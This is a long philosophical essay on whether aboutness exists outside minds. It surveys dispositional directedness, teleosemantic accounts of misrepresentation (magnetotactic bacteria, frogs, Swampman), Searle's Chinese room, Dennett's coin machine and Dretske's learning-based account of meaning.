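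The marks may also be too weak to show much. It is possible that there are golden mountains, even if none exists, but this possibility is not about a golden mountain in the way a thought is. Oderberg adds that the object of knowledge must exist, which had already caused trouble for Chisholm's tests, and that human mortality, if it is a power, is certain to manifest itself. He concludes that the possible non-existence of the object is a red herring, since it is a feature of only some thoughts and only some powers.

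A more serious difference is that a power doesn't represent anything as being the case. The gullible man's belief represents elephants as being in your yard, so it is false if there are none there. Salt's solubility isn't false if the salt stays dry. A defender can reply that wanting an apple isn't true or false either, which may be why Place's example is so persuasive. But Joe's desire remains unsatisfied if he never gets an apple, whereas salt that stays dry isn't lacking or defective.

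Molnar replied that some mental states have intentionality without representing anything. He argued, for example, that a pain is directed at the place where it hurts but does not represent it. O'Connor finds the example provocative but the argument too brief to convince. Anyone who agrees with Brentano that a location appears to us in pain will say that pain does present something. Oderberg, by contrast, thinks that a pain has so few of the marks of thought that it may be just another case of the directedness found in physical things. Bauer disagrees with Molnar and holds that powers do represent.

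Bird has two further objections. He says that thoughts are *extrinsic*, meaning that they depend on things outside the thinker, whereas an object has its powers regardless of its surroundings. He also says that objects cause thoughts, not the reverse. *Physical Intentionality, Extrinsicness, and the Direction of Causation* (2016) answers that "extrinsic" can mean two things and that powers resemble thoughts in both senses. It also rejects the objection about causation, which looks weak in any case, because Joe's wanting an apple may cause him to eat one, just as the salt's solubility helps to explain its dissolving.

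### Ends without minds

Oderberg tries to say what directedness is without metaphor. He revives the Aristotelian idea of a *final cause*, the end for which a thing acts, and the scholastic principle that every agent acts for an end. The scholastics used "agent" to mean anything that brings something about, including fire.

He explains having an end as *specific indifference*. Salt is limited to a specific range of behaviour in water. It dissolves, and it does not grow leaves or turn into gold. Within that range it is indifferent to circumstances, such as whether the water is in a glass or a bucket. No little agent inside the grain pulls it towards its end. If there were one, the agent's behaviour would have to be explained by another end, and so on without limit.

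On this account, directedness is part of how the salt is built to behave, not a relation between the salt and some water or a future event. Oderberg compares it to hearing. He needs sounds in order to hear, but he would still have the power of hearing if there were no sounds. This removes the problem of a relation in which one of the related things doesn't exist, which had led Brentano to call thinking "quasi-relational". It also leaves directedness with rather little content. A critic may accept that salt can do some things and not others, and still see no reason to call any of them its end.

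Oderberg answers that without ends there could be no ordinary causes either. Fire burns wood but not water, and he thinks it can do so only because it is ordered to some effects rather than others. A critic might object that this explains no more than the doctor in Molière who attributes opium's effect to its "dormitive virtue". Chemists explain why salt dissolves by describing how water molecules pull its ions apart. But the ability to pull ions apart is another power, so Oderberg can ask why water molecules have that effect rather than some other.

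Oderberg still does not think that powers have intentionality in the full sense. Salt always dissolves in water by the same kind of process, and only the circumstances vary. When someone thinks about birds, the content itself can vary, since he may think of their flight and ignore how they breed, or the other way round. Oderberg calls this selection *abstraction* and finds nothing like it in physical powers. A materialist will object that the state of the brain fixes what a person thinks just as the nature of salt fixes how it dissolves. Oderberg mentions this objection and leaves it to the materialist to explain abstraction in physical terms. He answers the question of whether there is physical intentionality in words he imagines Aquinas using: "Not strictly speaking, but in a way."

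Aquinas's ends are distinct from his *esse intentionale*. The air receives colour from a wall without becoming coloured, whereas salt's directedness is part of what makes it salt and does not come from water. A fire that heats the air acts for an end, but on Aquinas's account the heat it produces has natural rather than intentional being in the air. So someone can believe in ends throughout nature without finding *esse intentionale* everywhere.

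In the *Summa Theologiae* (I.2.3), Aquinas argues that things without knowledge tend towards an end only if something with knowledge directs them, as an archer directs an arrow. If he is right, the directedness of salt comes from a mind, though not a human one. Oderberg leaves open whether ends in nature need this further explanation.

### If everything is directed at something

If Place and Molnar are right, wolves, thermostats and computers are all directed at something, but so are stones, and we need some other feature to tell them apart.

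Place looked for one in *negative feedback*, in which a system detects that it has strayed from its course and corrects itself. A stone that glances off a ledge does not return to its old path, but a wolf chasing a deer turns when the deer turns. Thermostats also correct themselves, but Place noted that people choose the goal for them. He thought only animals had chosen goals, at least until the recent development of "intelligent" machines.

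These differences concern how a thing reaches its outcome and where its goal comes from. We can't learn either from directedness alone. A computer that would print a letter if someone pressed a key is directed at printing. The key is also directed at cracking, since it would crack if someone hit it with a hammer.

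## A bacterium and a frog: how a representation can be wrong

Neither information nor the directedness of powers explains how anything, such as a belief, can be *wrong* about something. Information can't be false on Dretske's definition, and salt that stays dry isn't false either. Many philosophers think that a state that could never be wrong would not represent anything.

Some philosophers explain error by means of functions, an approach called *teleosemantics*. A heart has the function of pumping blood even after it stops, and a brain state might have the function of indicating wolves even when it responds to a dog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), defenders of this approach usually take a thing's function to be whatever selection favoured that kind of thing for doing. Natural selection also works on creatures without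 minds, so perhaps a bacterium can be wrong too.

### Cow or horse

*Covariance II* discusses what the American philosopher Jerry Fodor called the "crude causal theory", on which a mental state means whatever reliably causes it. Suppose cows regularly put a farmer's brain into a certain state, and on dark nights horses do too. We would like to say that the state means *cow*, and that the farmer makes a mistake when a horse sets it off. But horses on dark nights are among the state's reliable causes, so on this theory it means *cow or horse on a dark night*, and the farmer is right about the horse. If a moose also sets the state off, its meaning expands to include moose, and the farmer is right again. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the theory keeps adding causes to the meaning with "or".

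Dretske's definition leads to the same result, since a state that horses sometimes produce carries only the information that there is a cow or a horse. We could say that only what causes the state in daylight fixes its meaning, but we would need a reason to choose daylight. We can't say that the farmer gets it right in daylight, since that assumes we already know what the state means. The state's function might provide an independent reason, if the state exists because it helped farmers, or their ancestors, deal with cows.

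### The bacterium

Some aquatic bacteria contain tiny magnets, called *magnetosomes*, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. The field lines slope, so bacteria that swim along them reach the mud, as *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) explains. There they find the water they need, which has little or no oxygen. In the northern hemisphere, the field lines slope down toward magnetic north.

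In his article *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske used these bacteria to look for "nature's way of making a mistake". If someone holds a bar magnet near a bacterium, they can lead it up into oxygen-rich water, where it dies. The same would happen if they took a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, where the way to magnetic north slopes up. Whether it has misrepresented anything depends on what the position of its magnets represents:

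| What the magnets represent | Near a bar magnet | In the southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| The direction of the magnetic field around the bacterium | No error | No error |
| The direction of the earth's magnetic north | Error | No error |
| The direction of oxygen-poor water | Error | Error |

The magnets helped earlier bacteria find safe water by lining them up with the field. Selection favoured the magnets for doing both, so their function doesn't obviously settle whether the bacterium has misrepresented anything. Dretske concluded that this was not yet a clear case of error.

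He thought that learning would settle what a state represents. Suppose a young deer first recognises wolves by their scent, later by their howl, and later still by the alarm calls of birds. We can't say that its brain state represents just the scent, because the howl produces it too. We also can't say that it represents *scent or howl or alarm call*, because the deer can always learn another sign. Only the wolf stays constant as the signs change, so on his view the state represents the wolf. The bacterium can't learn new signs, so its state has no definite meaning of this kind.

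Slater argues that this appeal to learning still doesn't make misrepresentation possible. It also awkwardly implies that a newborn animal could not misperceive anything through the senses it was born with. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, though he kept it for states whose content explains behaviour.

### The frog

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. These are usually insects, but it will also snap at a pellet if someone flicks one by. Did the frog misrepresent the pellet as food, or did it correctly represent something small, dark and moving? Most modern philosophers think a frog's seeing is mental, so this case can't show that aboutness exists outside minds. But it shows that philosophers who use functions to explain what a state is about can reach different answers.

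Ruth Millikan starts with whatever uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and the machinery that controls the frog's tongue is the consumer. To find out what the signal means, we ask what had to be true on the occasions when this machinery helped the frog's ancestors survive. Food had to be there, so the signal means roughly "frog food here now", and it is false when the pellet triggers it.

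Millikan applies the same account to signals between animals. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and otherwise wasted energy, so the slap means danger. It can mean this even if beavers often slap the water when there is no danger, as long as there was danger often enough that diving in response helped on balance. Millikan therefore doesn't need Dretske's probability of 1, or his assumptions about which faults to ignore.

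Karen Neander starts with what produces the representation. On her view, selection favoured the frog's visual system because it responded to certain causes by going into a certain state, and that state represents those causes. Selection can favour only a sensitivity that some ancestor had. Frogs' eyes detect what is small, dark and moving, but they have never detected whether something was nutritious. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and the frog is right about the pellet. It can still make mistakes, since a frog with a certain kind of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

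One objection to Neander is that the frog's eye responds to light, so the frog should represent only patterns of light. She replies that selection favoured responding to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round.

David Papineau starts with desires, and holds that a desire is for whatever effect selection favoured it for producing. A belief's content is the condition that would guarantee that actions based on it satisfy the desires behind them. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, she believes that there is food in it, because that would make her trip succeed. A frog probably doesn't have beliefs and desires that combine in this way, and Papineau used to doubt that its states had any definite content. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) gives a more general account, on which the content of a monkey's alarm call is the circumstance in which the other monkeys'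 response would help them survive. This account presumably implies, as Millikan's does, that the pellet fools the frog.

Paul Pietroski challenges Millikan's theory with an invented example. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that no snorf are nearby. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk up to it. It seems much more natural to say that the state means red, as Neander's theory implies.

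Millikan accepts the consequence and replies that a state can represent more than what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never think that there was food ahead, because nobody can see that something is nutritious. Neander can say that her theory covers only sensory states, but then she needs a different account of other states, such as thoughts about tomorrow, which aren't caused by what they represent.

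Whether the bacterium made a mistake also depends on which theory we choose. In *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on Millikan, DeLancey says that on her theory the magnets mean something like "this way is away from the poisonous oxygen", so the bacterium misrepresents. But he also points out that the magnetic field turns the magnets, not the oxygen. On Neander's theory, which gives the better answer about the kimu, the magnets would seem to represent the field, if anything, and the bacterium would be right even though it swam to its death.

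Some philosophers think this disagreement is harmless, because a frog's state may not have a meaning precise enough to settle it. Others see a deeper failure. In the blog debate *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan said that neither information nor functions are enough to give mental representations the precise content we take them to have.

### Error without functions

Fodor tried to explain error without relying on functions or history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates the first version of his theory, *asymmetric dependence*, to 1987. He observed that wrong causes depend on right ones. A horse that looks like a cow on a dark night sets off the farmer's *cow* state only because cows do. But if the farmer bought a lamp and horses stopped fooling him, cows would still set it off. Since the connection with horses depends on the connection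 with cows, and not the reverse, the state means *cow*.

But cows set off the state only by looking like cows, and a good enough model of a cow would set it off too. If the look stopped setting off the state, cows would stop too, but if all cows changed their appearance, anything with the old look would still set it off. So the state's connection with cows depends on its connection with the look, and by Fodor's test the state should mean *cow-like look*. The horse on the dark night had that look, so on this reading the farmer was not mistaken.

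Fodor could reply that the farmer also recognises cows by their smell, their mooing and what his neighbours tell him, so his state doesn't depend on any one visual appearance. This reply resembles Dretske's appeal to learning and has the same limitation, since it may help with farmers but not with a bacterium that has only one way of finding safe water.

*Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici 2012) raises a problem for Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. We can at least make sense of the possibility that nothing is really coloured and that our experiences of colour are wrong in the same way every time. But if a red experience is *always* wrong, there are no correct cases for the wrong ones to depend on, and no past occasions on which redness was there and helped anyone.

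### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself formed by a chance collision of particles. Swampman could go to Davidson's house, greet his friends and talk about philosophy without anyone noticing a difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from past selection, his parts have no functions and his brain states are not about anything, which most people find hard to believe.

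Swampman's eyes respond to a wall as Davidson's would, so by Dretske's 1981 definition his states could carry information about the wall from the start. But on these theories, none of his states could be true or false.

Teleosemanticists have answered in several ways:

- **Our intuition misleads us.** Neander says that in nature nothing as intricate as an eye exists without a history of selection. We are therefore in the habit of attributing functions to anything that looks designed, and we do the same with Swampman's eyes and thoughts.
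- **Aboutness has a hidden nature.** In 1700 people could imagine water that was not H₂O, but there could be no such thing. Millikan and Neander think a Swampman with thoughts is impossible in the same way. Being someone's child also depends on history, and however much Swampman looks like a member of Davidson's family, he isn't one.
- **The theory concerns the actual world.** Papineau says that aboutness depends on selection in creatures that really exist, whatever might be true of an imaginary one. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up the aim of explaining what aboutness *is*.
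- **Functions don't need a history.** Bence Nanay says, roughly, that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes then have functions at once, though critics doubt that this is a good account of functions.

In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan describes connections that normally occur together when a man thinks about his wife. His thoughts come from his past with her, she causes them, and his intentions concerning her affect her. Millikan asks what we should say if one connection were missing, for example if electric shocks had wired his brain. Swampman is hard to judge partly because he has many of the usual features of a thinker without the history that normally comes with them.

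*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* shows that the intuition also depends on where Swampman is. If he appeared somewhere without oxygen, where light was chaotic and nothing resembled anything on Earth, even people who trust the intuition would be inclined to say that he had few or no thoughts about things. They seem to be judging how well his abilities fit his surroundings, not just what is in his head.

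Consciousness makes the case harder. If experience depends only on the body's present state, Swampman has an experience of red when he looks at a red wall. It then seems to him that something is red, and that sounds like a state that could be wrong. Dretske denied that experience depends only on the body's present state. Neander and Papineau suggested that Swampman could have experiences that were not about anything. Someone who thinks aboutness comes from consciousness will find both answers unconvincing, and the psychological view seems to have the simpler explanation here.

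### Relations that a system can exploit

Nicholas Shea has developed a theory that gives functions and information separate jobs. He calls it *varitel semantics*, partly because it allows several kinds of relation to give a state its content. He looks for three things that usually occur together in nature:

1. A system produces some outcome *robustly*, which means in response to different inputs and in different circumstances.
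2. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival has *stabilised* the outcome. Alternatively, a designer may have given the system its function.
3. Parts inside the system stand in relations to the environment that the system can *exploit* in producing the outcome.

An exploitable relation may be a correlation, such as the one between a state of a wolf's brain and the direction of the deer it is chasing. It may also be a structural correspondence, like that of a good map, where the distances between marks match the distances between places, so a traveller can use it to plan a route. Something inside an animal could work the same way. Egan notes that Shea's account also requires that the relation be to something relevant to performing the function, and that the system process the state by an algorithm that is crucial to its success.

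This explains how the wolf can be wrong. If its brain state normally correlates with the deer's direction, and the wolf uses that correlation to catch deer, then the state represents that direction. When a deer doubles back unseen, the state wrongly represents it as still ahead. On Shea's account, aboutness requires both the relation that Dretske and Klima emphasised and a system that depends on that relation to do its job.

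The requirement of robustness excludes some very simple systems. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature drops doesn't meet it, but one that also closes them when it gets dark just about does. A bacterium steered only by magnets would presumably fail, but one that could also detect oxygen and turn back might pass.

Shea's theory still depends on history, so Swampman has no representations when he first appears. But Shea counts contributions to an individual's survival as part of that history, so Swampman could presumably acquire some soon after, once seeing and avoiding cars had kept him alive.

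### What scientists call a representation

Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, says that cognitive scientists posit things inside a system that "stand for, or are about" other things, often outside it. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, used a survey to test whether researchers know what they are looking for when they posit such things. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of whom worked in the United States.

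Participants read short descriptions of experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, mainly of faces. They then rated how far they agreed that the brain's activity *represented* the pictures, was *about* them, *identified* them, *carried information* about them, *responded* to them or *processed* them. Each of four studies examined a different feature:

| What the study examined | Result |
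|---|---|
| Whether a single neuron or a whole brain area responded | It made almost no difference |
| Whether the area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists were readier to say "represents" if it responded only to faces; for neuroscientists the difference was not significant |
| Whether the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces | No detectable effect on "represents" |
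| Whether an area for faces was in error when it once responded to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny it; philosophers were less unwilling to accept it |

Large majorities in all three fields said that cognition involves representations. But in the first study, the neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain's activity represented the pictures or was about them. They were much more willing to say that it responded to the pictures or carried information about them. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation scientists use is imprecise, and that scientists should perhaps reform it or give it up.

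The network result does not count directly against teleosemantics, because participants learned what the brain area contributed to a larger system, but not what evolution or learning had favoured it for doing. The error result is more relevant, though someone could reasonably regard a single response to a house as noise.

Richmond (2023), in a published commentary on the study, argues that scientists can use a concept without using it to classify things. Engineers model traffic as a fluid, but if a survey asked them whether traffic *is* a fluid, we couldn't judge from their answers how useful the model was. Calling brain activity a representation might likewise help scientists explain it even if they can't say exactly which activity qualifies. This is a good reason to keep the word for now, but it doesn't show that neuroscience has discovered where aboutness begins.

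### Outside minds, but not everywhere

If teleosemantics is right, Brentano's followers draw the boundary of aboutness too narrowly, and Klima draws it too widely. A wolf's footprint and its scent mark on a tree both carry information about the wolf. But wolves leave scent marks for other wolves to respond to, while selection never favoured footprints for the information they carry. On Millikan's theory, then, only the scent mark can represent something. Wax, coloured air and salt aren't about anything on this theory either. Representing takes a particular sort of function, since a heart has a function but doesn't represent anything. Selection can provide the right sort without a mind. Learning can provide it too, and perhaps so can the training of an artificial network.

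It is less clear that this takes aboutness beyond minds. Feser (2010) points out that it isn't obvious how functions explain meaning where no biological need is involved, as in thoughts about centaurs. A teleosemanticist can reply that a thinker can combine concepts that already have content, but this still has to be worked out. Tyler Burge, by contrast, objects that these theories attribute representations to plants and bacteria, where representations explain nothing. He thinks representation begins with senses that can, for instance, register an object as the same size as it comes closer. Schulte has shown how teleosemantics could adopt this condition. It would then exclude the bacterium, and perhaps everything else that most people would say has no mind.

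Those who think the bacterium represents something can say that we must mention oxygen to explain why such bacteria have magnets at all. Burge could agree, since that explains how they evolved. But to explain why this one swam up towards the bar magnet, we need to mention only its magnets and the field.

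## The Chinese room and the coin machine: meaning that comes from people

If natural selection can make a state inside a bacterium be about something, perhaps engineers can do the same for a state inside a machine. The American philosopher John Searle thought they could never do it just by writing a program. In his view, a computer's symbols are about hamburgers or coins only because people read them that way. Dennett says much the same about a machine that checks coins, but he thinks this is true of our own thoughts too.

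### A man who follows the rules

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Readers aren't told whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with some general information about restaurants can answer that he didn't. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story.

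In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined carrying out a computer program by hand. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing. People pass in more Chinese symbols, and rules in English tell him which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. The people outside call what they send in "stories" and "questions", and what he sends out "answers". Eventually the rules and his skill at following them become so good that his answers match a native speaker's. He still can't tell that a story is about hamburgers, though he would understand the same story in English.

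The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets the argument out in roughly this way:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would come to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle said that his argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's programs, so it should apply equally to a language model. He also meant it to cover intentionality in general, and combined it with the premise that brains cause intentionality in people and animals. If both the argument and the premise are right, brains must cause intentionality by some means other than just running a program, and anything else with intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's.

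Searle's view leaves room for thinking machines. He said that brains are machines, and that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, just as something without chlorophyll might be able to photosynthesize. But he didn't say which of the brain's powers matter. A computer also has physical powers beyond what its program contributes, and we can't tell from his argument whether they are the right ones.

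### The whole room, and a room with a camera

The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scrap paper and the stock of symbols. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and even leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

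This reply assumes that if something inside a person understands Chinese, the person does too. Jack Copeland questions this by pointing out that parts of our brains may solve difficult equations when we catch a ball, though we couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole imagines that the questions in Chinese include "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't express Searle's beliefs or memories. If anyone understood them, it would be a separate mind created by the program, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese wouldn't show that nobody there understood it.

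Searle had already considered a version of this idea. He said that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. A critic will say that this is the very point in dispute. But Searle also asked why anyone should believe in a second mind. The only evidence for it is the good answers, and the example was meant to make us doubt that good answers prove understanding. Neither side seems to win. The critics have shown that there might be understanding in the room that Searle doesn't share, and he has shown that good answers don't prove it.

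Other critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle replied that this already concedes that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot, receiving some symbols from the camera and sending out others that move the legs. Nobody has told him that the symbols do this, so he just has more symbols to manipulate.

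On the broad view, the symbols from the camera could still carry information about a hamburger, whether or not the man inside knows it. Searle thought the word "information" was ambiguous here. If processing information includes understanding what it is about, computers don't do it. If it doesn't, stomachs and rainstorms process information too, and it is up to observers to interpret what goes in and comes out.

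The last step isn't justified. Tracks in the snow carry information in Dretske's sense even when no one is there to interpret them. The robot example shows that the symbols aren't about hamburgers *for the man*, but it doesn't show that they aren't about hamburgers for the robot, or at all. Fodor made a similar point. He agreed that running a program isn't enough, but he thought that the right causal connections with the world might be. A connection that passes through a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind, but that doesn't rule out the others. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew what the right kind was.

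### Does anything compute by itself?

In 1980 Searle took it for granted that computers manipulate symbols, and denied only that the symbols mean anything to them. Ten years later he thought he had conceded too much. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued as follows:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols, such as 0s and 1s.
2. Physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol. Somebody has to treat it as one.
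3. Physics alone therefore doesn't make anything a computer.

Suppose an electronic gate puts out a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If we count a high voltage as 1 and a low one as 0, the gate computes "and", because it gives a 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we count a high voltage as 0 and a low one as 1, the same gate computes "or", because it gives a 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Nothing about the voltages determines which reading we should choose.

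Searle drew a more extreme conclusion from the usual definition of computation. By that definition, he said, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the structure of the program. He accepted that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between the states of a program. But he thought computation would still depend on an observer, just as a rock shaped like a chair doesn't function as a chair until somebody uses it as one.

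One can reply that the gate responds to voltages in the same way whatever we call them. Perhaps the mind depends on patterns of this sort, and the names "0" and "1" are just a convenience. Searle agreed that such patterns exist in nature, but he denied that they explain anything the underlying physics doesn't. He observed that a word processor shares many patterns with an old typewriter, but nobody thinks we can explain how typewriters work by saying they run word-processing programs.

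That is fair for typewriters, because their keys and levers fully explain what they do. It is less clearly fair for brains, where a pattern shared by many different arrangements of cells might explain behaviour that a description of each cell would not.

The man in the room at least follows rules, since he reads them and acts on them. Searle said that a computer doesn't literally follow any rules, and that we merely design it to behave as if it did.

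### A drinks machine goes to Panama

Dennett's example is a drinks machine in the United States that accepts quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a state Dennett calls Q, and it accepts the coin. A metal slug of the right size and weight can also put it into Q. We then say the machine has made a mistake, because the people who built and own it wanted it to detect quarters.

Suppose that someone takes the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as quarters, and an ordinary vending machine can't distinguish them. If a tourist had put a quarter-balboa into the machine in the United States, Q would have been a mistake. But if the owner of a Panamanian drinks business chooses the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, then Q is correct when a quarter-balboa goes in and a mistake when a quarter does, even though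 nothing inside the machine has changed.

If the machine had reached Panama by accident, Dennett says, its first acceptance of a local coin would have meant nothing. Its acceptances would begin to mean something once people there put the machine to use. A built-in counter that had recorded every coin since the machine left the factory wouldn't change this.

Dennett expected Searle, Fodor and Dretske to agree with him about the machine, since they all thought such artifacts have only derived intentionality. They disagree with him when he applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose Jones looks out of his window and thinks he sees a horse. We then take him to a planet that has no horses, only schmorses, which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When he sees one, does he wrongly believe it is a horse, or rightly believe it is a schmorse? Many philosophers think this question must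 have an answer, even if nobody can discover it, but Dennett thinks it may not have one.

He supports this with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and keep out of danger. Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans and learn from its mistakes. It may have to bargain with other robots, and one of them might talk it into doing something that harms you.

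If artifacts can have only derived intentionality, the robot's plans are about energy and danger only because you built it to protect you. But the biologist Richard Dawkins has described living things, including us, as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection favored brains like ours because they helped genes survive. Dennett concludes that if the robot's aboutness is derived, ours is too, and comes from natural selection.

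### Who lent it to us?

The best reply on Searle's side is that nothing can lend aboutness it doesn't have. A signpost can get its aboutness from us because we already have thoughts about villages, and a robot can get its aboutness from you because you can want it to find energy. But natural selection doesn't want or think about anything, as Dennett himself insists. Searle once asked those who call the brain a computer, "And who is the user?" The question also applies to the coin machine, though he wasn't discussing it. A quarter detector can become a detector of quarter-balboas because somebody in Panama uses it as one, but nobody uses our brains that way. Natural selection may have caused us to have thoughts, as it caused us to have teeth, without lending those thoughts their aboutness.

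This seems right about the word "derived". Dennett saw the difficulty and asked how literal aboutness could depend on something that has aboutness only metaphorically. He answered that natural selection responds to reasons without representing them. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a sound, though nobody had to notice the difference.

Dennett can also give up the word and keep his main point, that nothing beyond our functions and history settles what we are thinking about. Where these leave two interpretations open, as they do for the coin machine on its way to Panama, he thinks no further fact makes one of them correct. To resist this, Searle's side has to say that we know more directly what we mean. Saul Kripke, for instance, thought it bizarre to suppose that he might not know directly whether he means *plus* by "plus". Dennett compares us with a newly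 hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest without any idea of what this achieves. We understand more of what we do than the chick does, but he doubts that our meanings ever become completely plain to us.

The reply also implies that being made for a purpose doesn't show that all of a thing's aboutness is borrowed. Parents may have a child because they need help on their farm, but it doesn't follow that her thoughts about cows get their aboutness from them. The same applies to the robot. Searle can accept this, because his objection was to programs, not to things having makers. Some of his allies might not like it, because anyone who thinks that *no* artifact could have aboutness of its own needs another argument.

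### Dretske changes sides, or seems to

In *Machines and the mental*, Dretske (1985) cited Searle with approval and held that the most sophisticated computers of the day lacked something essential to rational agents. This may surprise readers of his theory of information, since he attributed some intentionality to voltmeters. According to *Robot Intentionality IV*, a page of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he also thought that the aboutness of a cheap compass was enough to answer Searle.

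In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) denied that computers do arithmetic. We add, and we use computers to do it, much as we use a spade to dig. The computer itself manipulates electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. If he is right, this answers a common objection to Searle, who had observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. The objection is that a computer that simulates addition really does add.

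This is compatible with what he said about compasses and other instruments. Unlike a compass needle's position, which depends on the magnetic field, the impulses that we read as "4" don't depend on there being four of anything. They stand for four because we chose them to.

Dretske wanted more than information. Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, quotes him as saying that we need to know what the symbols mean "to the system performing the operations". For Dretske, a symbol means something to a system only if its meaning affects what the system does. His example in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered even if they had meant something else, or nothing. A computer's symbols seem to be like her words, since the machine responds only to their voltages.

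### How a meaning could do some work

One could raise the same worry about brains, since a brain cell responds to chemicals and electrical charges, not to what they mean. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske answered that what a state indicates can explain *why it came to control behaviour*, even if only the state's physical properties cause the behaviour each time.

Suppose a hen lives in a yard with a feeder and a lamp. When the lamp is green, pecking at the feeder releases grain. When it isn't, pecking releases nothing. Learning could then proceed like this:

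1. Some state in the hen's brain occurs when the lamp is green. It indicates the green lamp, but it doesn't yet make her peck.
2. She pecks at various times, and gets grain only if the state is present.
3. These rewards strengthen the connection between the state and pecking.
4. The state now makes her peck.

If the state had occurred at random, pecking would have been no more rewarding when it was present, and the connection would not have formed. So the state causes the pecking because it indicated the green lamp. Dretske says that learning has *recruited* the state, giving it the function of indicating the lamp. If a green leaf later triggers the state, the hen has made a mistake.

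A thermostat's metal strip also controls the furnace because of what it indicates, but an engineer who knew what it indicates connected it to the furnace for that reason. No engineer had to make such a connection for the hen's state. Dretske therefore told Dennett that an artifact could *acquire* original intentionality by learning, but couldn't have any when new.

Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the time when a state is acquiring its meaning and the time when it can be wrong, but nothing marks the end of the hen's learning period. If she pecks at a green leaf in the second week, we can't say whether she has made a mistake or the leaf is part of what the state has come to mean.

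Dennett asked why natural selection couldn't do for a species what learning does for a single animal. Hens might inherit a connection between an internal state and pecking because the state indicated something useful to their ancestors. Dretske replied in his book that selection explains why there are now hens with this connection, not why a particular hen's state makes her peck. The distinction is real, but it is hard to believe that so much depends on it. On Dretske's view, two hens could have the same connection, one by learning and one by inheritance, and only the first would peck because of what her state means.

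Machines can learn too, as Dietrich points out in a note. A floor-cleaning robot might have a sensor that responds to the fringe of a rug. If the robot keeps getting stuck there and learns to turn away when the sensor responds, then the response controls the wheels because of what it indicated, and no engineer had to know about the rug.

Dretske's condition doesn't seem to rule out the robot. Engineers, not the robot, decided that getting stuck was bad, but hens didn't decide that grain was good either. Dretske could exclude the robot by adding that the rewards must matter to the learner in a way that only a living thing could manage.

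### If thinking is computing

Dietrich comes to the opposite conclusion from Searle. He starts from *computationalism*, the hypothesis that cognition is the computation of functions. He doesn't claim to show that it is true, only what follows from it:

1. Human cognition is the computation of functions.
2. To explain a system as computing a function, we have to interpret its states as the function's inputs and outputs, and so give them content.
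3. Mental states therefore have content in this sense, and so do the states of anything else that we can explain in the same way.

Dietrich says that if aboutness is only this, it will turn out to be "almost a commonplace", and even thermostats will have it.

Dietrich doesn't accept every interpretation. Suppose one device finds 4 times 7 by adding four sevens, while another looks up the answer in a prefilled table. He says only the first multiplies, because it has a procedure for working out products it hasn't been given. A similar requirement might rule out the interpretation that Searle's wall is running WordStar. But Dietrich admits that there is no generally accepted way to exclude such interpretations. One could say, for example, that an object dropped into water computes how much water it will displace.

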